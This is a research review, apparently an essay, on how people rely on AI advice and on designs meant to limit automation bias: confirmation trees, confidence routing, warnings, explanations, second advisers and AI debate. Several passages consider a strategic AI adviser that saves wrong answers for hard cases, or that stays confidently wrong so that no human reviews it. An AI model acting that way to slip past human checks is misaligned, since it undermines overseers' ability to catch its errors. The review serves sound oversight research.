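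The tree would not outperform individual operators under every kind of advice in the drone task. When the slower, more reliable cue was wrong in the May 2026 experiment, operators were right 61.1% of the time, about the same as the tree. When that cue was right, they were right 90.3% of the time, compared with about 95% for the tree (own calculation).

Real drone operators' errors are not independent, because some objects, such as the targets in the September 2026 experiment by Baker and colleagues, are harder for everyone. If errors cluster on certain objects, two operators will both be right more often than p² suggests. The tree would then do somewhat better than the table shows when the cue is wrong, and three people voting without AI would do somewhat worse.

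The tree limits how much harm an AI can do. Even an AI that always gave the wrong answer could only force a team to rely on two people both being right. It could not make either of them less accurate, as a wrong cue can. But a strategic AI that knew it was part of a tree could save its wrong answers for cases that people find hard. The tree is the worst of the options in the first row of the table, where most people are wrong even without advice.

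### Three people and no AI

People who vote without any AI are unaffected by its errors. In the dim-light example, three operators voting without AI would be right 88% of the time, while the tree would be right 95% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. At the 83% AI reliability implied by the 2025 drone study, the tree would average 89%, barely more than the three operators (own calculation).

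The formulas for the two methods differ by a simple amount (own calculation):

tree's overall accuracy − accuracy of three people = 2p(1 − p)(r − p)

The tree is therefore better overall only when the AI is more reliable than the average person (r greater than p). In daylight, for example, operators working alone are right 94% of the time, so an AI that is right 83% of the time would make the team slightly less accurate than three people without it.

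In many tasks, AI is now more accurate than people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with three people voting without AI in six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, world events and rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than votes by 15 people. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's, so the AI's vote added information that another person's would not.

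The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The reasons to add people are therefore that someone must answer for the decision and that the AI may fail. The six overall accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the tree handles such failures.

### Do people and AI systems make the same mistakes?

An AI's natural errors tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, so people may get these cases wrong even when they judge independently. This would explain why the tiebreakers, who had never seen the AI's advice, were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong.

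*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference, based on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's decision. Committees were right on about 76% of the items that the language model Claude Sonnet got right (own calculation), but on only 36.7% of the items it got wrong.

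Committees whose members saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason, did even worse on the items Sonnet got wrong, with an accuracy of 20.6%. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying AI systems, they did so in only 11% of the responses that picked one of the three. The comparison with unassisted committees is observational, so some of the drop may have other causes, but it suggests that people lose much of their already limited ability to correct an AI when they see its answers.

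The overlap between human and AI errors varies by task. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), breast abnormalities that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, when forecasting, people and language models tended to make errors in the same direction. Asking the models to correct for human errors, to reason differently from people or to use other information did not reliably change this. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that human and AI errors hardly overlapped on a dataset called Hidden Agenda.

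Planted errors need not follow the natural pattern. If an attacker makes an AI label an obvious tank as harmless, almost anyone judging without the AI's advice would catch the error. Experimenters can create similarly obvious errors when they reverse correct predictions, as Rastogi and colleagues did. Independent judgement should protect people best against such errors. The results with natural errors may therefore underestimate how much the tree would help against crude tampering, and experiments with planted errors may overestimate how much it would help against the mistakes of an AI nobody has tampered with. To find out which applies, a team could have people judge a sample of cases without AI and measure how often they are right on those the AI gets wrong.

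### Cost, and speed under high workload

Advice needs one person per case, and the tree needs between one and two. The average number is:

people per case = 1 + (share of cases on which the first person and the AI disagree)

In dim light, with an AI that is right 83% of the time, the tree would need about 1.3 operators per object. Three-person voting would need about 2.3 if the third person voted only to break ties (own calculation).

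These averages can mislead if the AI's errors come in bursts. In the dim-light example, the first operator would disagree with the AI on 22% of objects when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. A run of wrong answers would more than triple the tiebreaker's work, perhaps when the team was busiest, but the sudden rise in disagreements would also warn the team that something had changed. Operators who see the cue before answering give a weaker warning, because they start to agree with the AI's mistakes.

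The tree also takes time. If the second operator started only after the first had answered, two operators working at the average unaided speed in dim light would take about 2.8 seconds (own calculation), longer than the 2.5 seconds allowed in the drone task. Both could instead judge every object at the same time, with the second answer used only after a disagreement. This would remove the delay but would no longer save labour, since every object would need two people. Berger and colleagues did not test the tree with live teams or vary workload, so it is unclear how well it would work under pressure.

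Breast screening offers a more realistic test of how much time independent judgements take. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and others settle disagreements, which is called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated. The AI halved the number of initial human readings. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the first centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the second, which also arbitrated cases where both readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

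Accuracy after arbitration was no worse with the AI than with two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set. But unlike tiebreakers in the tree, the arbitrators could see which areas the AI had marked. They removed about 3,900 false recalls by the first reader or the AI (own calculation), but they also overruled the AI in 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these women, the cancer was found only between screenings or at the next one. The arbitrators were sometimes right to distrust the AI's evidence, since in 36 of the 93 women it had not marked the cancer in the right place.

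*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also found that an AI second reader reduced total reading time by 32.1% but increased arbitration readings by 60.3%. The extra work may fall on different people, because some screening services allow radiographers to do first readings but not arbitration. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studies of past cases may underestimate the amount of arbitration in real use.

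### Letting the AI's confidence decide who judges

Using people only where the AI is unsure combines independent judgements with less human work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's language model, Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with a majority vote of people who had not seen it.

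The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human judgements for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked well on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, this evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly.

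The method gives no protection when the AI is confident and wrong. In this experiment, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person checked (own calculation). An AI with a built-in bias might give the same wrong answer all 50 times and appear completely sure, and a strategic adviser could do so on purpose. The tree is safer in this respect because a person judges every case, however confident the AI is.

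Confidence also doesn't reliably show whether the person or the AI is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would have been right on 78.0% of all items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The independent human answers were right on many of the items the AI got wrong, but the rules could not reliably identify those items.

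## Warnings, training, accountability and explanations

Keeping human judgements independent takes extra people or extra time. A less demanding approach is to leave the AI's advice on the screen and try to change how people use it. An organisation can warn people that the AI makes mistakes, let them practise with a faulty version, hold them responsible for their decisions or show them the reasons for the advice.

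Each of these measures could make people less willing to accept any advice, or it could help them tell right advice from wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects with a test that contains only wrong advice, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. When the AI is usually right, general suspicion can cause more mistakes than it prevents.

### Warnings about the AI's mistakes

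*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. For the first 60 samples, a label showed an AI's diagnosis. The AI was wrong about all ten samples with one mix of cells and right about the other 50. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, including five with the mix it had got wrong.

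In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, about half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated this comparison and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups (own calculation).

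| | Errors in the first phase | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 13.5% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

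Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = 0.005) but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. This difference could be due to chance, since a true reduction of about nine percentage points would be compatible with both results (own calculation). Even then, most of the harm would remain, because people without the AI misclassified only 4% of these samples.

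The warning may have done more to stop people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right. Every group with the AI misclassified 2% or fewer of those samples (own calculation). However, the task was too easy to show whether warned people were better at telling good advice from bad. People without the AI got about 97% of the same kinds of sample right (own calculation), so a warned person could have ignored the AI completely and lost very little accuracy. On a harder task, ignoring it could reduce accuracy substantially.

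A warning can also make people check more without making better decisions. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. In the first task, people who had read a warning about system errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly but did not make significantly more correct choices. There was little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. The paper doesn't report results separately for the applicants the dashboard misjudged.

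Neither study varied workload. A warning gives people a reason to check the advice but no extra time, so it is a doubtful safeguard for someone with 2.5 seconds per object. Its effect may also wear off. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, errors with wrong advice increased during the AI-assisted phase even among people who had read the warning. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating such warnings regularly.

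### When the warning comes from the AI

People may also accept an AI's own warnings too readily. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a fictitious report from an AI-text detector. The report said that either 7% or 87% of the content was AI-written. For about half of the teachers, it also marked four formulaic sentences in red and directed attention to them.

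With the 7% report, the paper received an average mark of 73 out of 100 without the red marking and 72 with it. With the 87% report, the averages were 61 and 52. The marked sentences were ordinary phrases, but teachers apparently took them as evidence when the score was high. Teachers who saw the high score were also more inclined to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how the paper was written.

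The study shows how strongly a number and some highlighting can influence a judgement. It cannot show how well teachers distinguish correct reports from false ones, because they all read the same paper and the experiment did not compare a correct report with an incorrect one. It also did not vary workload.

### Practice with failures

Experiencing an AI's mistakes may have more effect than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe several experiments with simulated industrial control systems in which people saw an automated aid fail during training, and later relied on it less and checked it more. Relying less on an aid helps only if people mainly stop following its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite research in which an AI's early mistakes made people less willing to follow it, but warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use a good system.

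Practice should help people tell good AI advice from bad when the AI's failures follow a pattern they can learn. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. In one part of the study, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed under a condition that participants had to discover. People who first saw information about the weather, satellites and angle of entry were better at recognising where the AI failed. However, they had no time limit, and reviewing this information takes time. A strategic adviser could also defeat this learning by changing the pattern.

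Training can also cover automation bias itself. Kupfer and colleagues summarise a flight-simulation experiment in which some participants learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the automation. These participants did better than those who received no such instruction and those who were only prompted to verify. Explaining why checking matters may therefore help more than only reminding people to check.

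General courses on AI are less certain to help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they receive AI training. But a larger overall benefit could mean only that trained doctors accept more advice, most of which is right. In the trial that gave doctors advice with planted errors, a 20-hour course did not prevent the harm.

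Kupfer and colleagues suggest inserting errors into a working AI system and pointing out the ones that people miss. This would give people regular experience of the AI's failures, and let an organisation measure how accurately they decide under their normal workload when the AI is wrong. The system would have to correct each planted error before anyone acted on it.

### Holding people responsible

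Accountability is supposed to make people check more carefully by giving them a stake in the result. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in earlier flight simulations who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the automation more and showed less automation bias. Such simulations usually involve several tasks at once, so this is some evidence that accountability can help busy people. Kupfer and colleagues do not say in their summary how accountability affected the use of correct advice.

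Kupfer and colleagues did not find the same benefit in their own experiment. They told one group that it was legally responsible for checking the dashboard and would have to justify its choices afterwards. This group neither checked significantly more nor chose better applicants than the control group. One possible reason is that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt responsible too. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when accountable only for the outcome.

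Accountability may work best when people can find out whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, immediate feedback and payment for correct answers helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. However, the experiment did not test feedback and payment separately, and few jobs provide feedback so quickly.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad by exposing faulty reasoning. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and on conditions such as rain. An automated aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For half the missions, a fuller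 display showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how it had calculated each vehicle's scores.

Students accepted 91% of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 86% without it. They rejected wrong recommendations about equally often, 73% with the display and 72% without it. With the display, they also made correct decisions about a second faster and reported a slightly lower workload.

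Students did get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15). But they also became more willing to agree with the aid, which cancelled out the benefit when the aid was wrong. If that willingness had not changed, they would have rejected about five percentage points more of the wrong recommendations (own calculation). During practice missions without the aid, the students were right about 83% of the time, so wrong advice still seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even with the fuller display (own calculation).

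An earlier study, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), found a similar result in 193 people using an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. A fuller display raised correct acceptance from 88% to 94%, where people also had to recognise whether the aid's information was accurate. It also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered reported workload. But it did not significantly improve people's ability to reject wrong advice. When using the 90% reliable aid, they rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one.

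Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the fuller display less closely when the aid was usually right. Another possible reason is that the display showed the conditions the aid had used, whereas some errors came from conditions it had left out. People could notice these only by going back to the map and looking for them.

Neither experiment tested these displays under severe time pressure. People had 25 seconds per mission in one and 60 in the other, and usually needed much less. A clearer display may reduce workload, but a busy operator might use the time saved to make more decisions rather than check the advice.

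### Showing the AI's confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues also showed about half of their students how confident the aid was. The aid was right 90% of the time when "highly confident" and 60% of the time when "somewhat confident", and the students knew this. Across all missions, these labels did not significantly affect how often students accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice.

The labels changed how willing the students were to accept the aid's recommendations, but did not make them significantly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. When the label indicated high confidence, they accepted 91% of correct recommendations and rejected 64% of wrong ones. When it indicated only some confidence, they accepted 87% of the correct ones and rejected 74% of the wrong ones.

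Better use of the labels could have raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy when the aid was wrong. Someone who is right 83% of the time alone, and who always follows highly confident advice and ignores the rest, would be right 86.5% of the time overall, compared with about 83% for students who had the labels and the simpler display. But because that person would also follow every highly confident mistake, they would be right on only 66% of the missions where the aid was wrong, compared with the students' 72% (own calculation).

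Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an automated aid to make decisions about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

### An explanation has to be easy to check

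Like the advice itself, an explanation can protect people only if checking it is easier than solving the case. A drone operator can quickly check an explanation that cites a gun barrel, but checking one that cites the overall shape of a tank means doing the original task.

A time limit makes this condition stricter. If checking an explanation takes two seconds and solving the case takes ten, the explanation can help someone who has between two and ten seconds. Someone with less time cannot check it, and someone with more could solve the case without it. If checking takes as long as solving, the explanation doesn't help under any time limit. High workload can also remove the benefit by slowing down the check.

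Even a quick check is useful only if it gives different results for right and wrong advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed the AI more when they saw that its separate assessments of the photographs and technical data agreed, although the AI was right just as often when they disagreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

People may also look for the wrong signs in an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features that made quiz players trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors resisted wrong AI advice on tutoring questions better than lay people when both saw only the AI's answer, giving a wrong answer 66% of the time compared with 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

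Evidence that people can check for themselves may work better than an argument. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which explanations did not significantly affect the performance of human-AI teams. But checking a source takes time, so the benefit of sources might disappear under high workload.

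### False reasons for correct advice

An explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Participants classified 12 buildings with or without an AI, then six more without it. The AI's answers were always right, but one group received false explanations for them.

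| | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with a false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

False explanations lowered accuracy in the main task compared with correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly compared with the AI's answer alone. Afterwards, people who had seen false explanations scored about nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). They still did better than people who had never had the AI, probably because they had learned something about the styles from the correct answers.

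The clearest harm from false explanations was to people's understanding. When Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to describe the three styles, those who had seen false explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). A language model graded the descriptions. Such misunderstandings could matter later, when people have to judge a case alone or recognise an AI mistake.

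All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 100%, and one who rejected an answer after spotting a false explanation would have lost a point. The experiment therefore cannot show whether false explanations would make people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. It also did not vary workload.

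## A second adviser, or an AI that argues the other side

An AI that explains its own advice may justify a mistake instead of exposing it. A second source can expose the mistake by giving a different answer. Someone too busy to check every case can then focus on those where the sources disagree.

Designers can provide this second source in several ways. A second AI can judge each case separately, so the person sees both answers. An AI can act as a devil's advocate and object to whatever a group seems about to decide. Two AIs can also argue for opposite answers in a debate, and a person decides which is right.

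If a second AI is free to agree, its disagreement is a warning that the decision may be wrong. An AI told to play devil's advocate objects to good decisions as well as bad ones, and AIs assigned opposite sides of a debate always disagree, so people can learn only from their arguments, not from the fact that they disagree.

### What agreement between two AIs is worth

Suppose two AI advisers are each wrong 20% of the time in a task with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If all their errors have the same cause, such as a flaw in shared training data, both are wrong in 20%. The table also shows the case where the correlation between their errors is 0.5 (own calculation).

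| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Advisers disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Share of the first adviser's mistakes that a disagreement reveals | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

If the two advisers made errors independently, a person who checked only the cases where they disagreed would look at about a third of all cases and could catch 80% of the first adviser's mistakes. If they made exactly the same errors, they would always agree, so the second adviser would reveal none of the first's mistakes and would give the person false reassurance.

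Agreement between two advisers is also worthless if an attacker controls both. An attacker who controlled only one, like the strategic adviser in the trivia teams, could still avoid detection by giving wrong answers only when the other AI was likely to make the same mistake.

### Quiz teams with two AI helpers

The May 2026 study *AI, Take the Wheel* shows how people use two advisers. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI helpers from a pool of 16. Entrants in an earlier competition had built the helpers from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, up to three players agreed on an answer, then saw each helper's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

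The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen helper was right 59.4% of the time. At least one helper was right on 77.6% of questions, so both were right on about 41% and neither on about 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 16% (own calculation), so some questions seem to have been hard for both.

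The two helpers gave the same answer about half the time (own calculation). Teams were right in 100% of the cases analysed when they changed their answer to one that both helpers had given, compared with about 85% (own calculation) when they changed an answer after the helpers had disagreed.

The perfect score is misleading because the analysis left out questions that the players and both helpers all got wrong, which is where shared errors would appear. Across all questions, when both helpers gave the same answer, it was probably right only about four times in five (own calculation).

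It is also unclear how often a shared wrong answer misled teams that had started with the right one. The paper's text gives a rate above 10%, but its detailed results show that no team abandoned a correct answer in 421 cases where the helpers agreed. The rate was 12.9% in the 62 cases where neither helper supported the team's correct answer.

Disagreement between the helpers did not always prompt teams to reconsider. In 31 cases, one helper repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% of the other cases where they started out wrong.

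### Larger panels and second opinions

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AIs with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions about people's incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered first, then read each AI's prediction and explanation. Every AI was right in 70% of cases.

Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (average accuracy 73.7% vs. 70.6%) and dating (median 68% vs. 64%), but not significantly better for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

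The table shows how often people advised by three AIs gave up their own answer when most of the panel disagreed with it. The figures for wrong majorities are 100% minus the study's rates of keeping a correct answer.

| | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, one dissenter | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
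| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI roughly halved how often people followed wrong advice, but it also made them reject much more of the right advice. In two of the tasks, people followed a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They seem to have responded to the number of AIs on each side rather than to which side was correct. Relying on the number can still raise accuracy, because a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. But Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy an AI many times to create an "artificial majority".

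Earlier experiments found the same trade-off with a single second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative with help from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who also saw another person's answer followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. In the second, with 516 people, the researchers attributed these human answers either to a person or to another AI, which made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw a second opinion.

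The quality of the second opinions may explain part of this result. The researchers chose some of these opinions because they matched the AI's on only about 30% of the reviews. If the AI is right 75% of the time, someone who agrees with it 30% of the time can be right at most 55% of the time (own calculation). The AI was therefore right in most of that group's disagreements with it.

### Debates before a human judge

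Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Task | Access to sources | Debate | Single adviser |
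|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories, human debaters (2023) | Judges could not read the story | 84% | 74% |
| Questions about stories, AI debaters (2023) | Judges could not read the story | 78% | 80% |
| Questions about stories, AI debaters (2024) | Judges saw only verified quotes | 88% | 78% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | AIs cited reference sources | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Claims about science and technology (2026) | No source text | 57.6% | 48.8% |

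The first two rows come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which found no gain from debate between AIs. The AIs of the time were unconvincing when they argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a single AI argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate raised judges' accuracy to 88%, from 60% when judges saw only the question and the two answers. The debaters could read the story, and a tool checked whether their quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without the tool, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges were also a select group, since the researchers kept only 21 of the 30 people they had trained.

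In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims that people already had strong beliefs about. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but was almost unchanged with a single adviser, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

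That average conceals large effects in opposite directions. Accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the single adviser was right, but fell from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong (own calculation). Debate was therefore far safer than a wrong adviser but less useful than a right one. If r is the share of cases on which the single adviser is right, the two methods give the same accuracy when:

84r + 37(1 − r) = 70

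r ≈ 0.70

An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would give better results than debate, if people responded to it in the same way (own calculation). Debate therefore makes most sense when the adviser is often wrong, or when its rare mistakes would be especially harmful.

The most recent experiment suggests a smaller benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten unfamiliar topics, such as nuclear fusion and black holes. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

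The debate group started with lower accuracy, which left more room for improvement. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance, and an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (own calculation). Still, only 4% of people who read the debate changed from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.5% of people with the single adviser.

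Carro and colleagues also simulated teams of three by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. The debate raised the accuracy of the teams' majority votes from 43.1% to 62.5%. When other participants discussed the question in live groups after reading a debate, their accuracy did not improve further.

### A devil's advocate in a group

A devil's advocate could help a group member who has noticed a mistake but does not want to contradict everyone else. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes group discussions in which a language model took this role. One junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The AI's effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant doubted that the AI was worth the extra mental effort.

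The paper also proposes a model of how workload might limit the benefit. In this model, a moderate number of objections improves a group's thinking, but too many overload its members and make them less willing to use the AI. The model is hypothetical, and the interview comments are weak evidence for it.

A devil's advocate poses a further risk when the group is already right, because it then has to argue for a wrong answer. The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that language models can do this well enough to mislead people.

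### Does a second voice help when time is short?

The main objection to all these designs is that they give people more to read or think about, perhaps when they have the least time. None of these studies varied workload, so none tested this objection directly.

Some designs take much more time than others. A drone operator with 2.5 seconds per object could take in a second coloured marker but not an argument. The debates by Carro and colleagues were up to 600 words long, which would take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words per minute (own calculation). In the COVID-19 experiment, each session took about 11 minutes. Shorter debates might not work, since Carro and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which short debates about stories did not make judges more accurate.

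Second opinions took less time, but they still slowed people down in the first film-review experiment when they often contradicted the AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues showed second opinions only on request, and decisions took no longer than they did without second opinions. People who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

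These participants may have behaved much like people in a hurry. Half of those in the first experiment finished all 20 reviews in under three minutes, which is less than nine seconds per review (own calculation), and each review was at least 280 words long. Few of them could have read the reviews in full, so many probably compared the two opinions instead of checking either one.

A second opinion is of little use to someone who cannot check the case. Take the two independent advisers that are each wrong 20% of the time. They agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. If the person accepts every shared answer and is right about a share p of the disagreements, then:

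overall accuracy = 64% + 32% × p

Someone who settles disagreements between the two advisers correctly 78% of the time reaches 89% accuracy overall, while someone who can only guess reaches 80%, the same as with one adviser (own calculation). High workload could therefore remove the benefit of a second adviser by leaving people to guess, even if reading the second answer took no time. The panels of five AIs may illustrate this. When they split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any of the three tasks, and people's confidence fell in two of them.

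Letting another AI judge a debate would save time, but the effect on accuracy varies by model. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

Disagreements may also become more common when people are busiest. If fog or darkness raised each adviser's error rate from 20% to 40%, the advisers would disagree in 48% of cases instead of 32% (own calculation). A team could pass the disputed cases to a second person, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, but only if that person had time to examine them.
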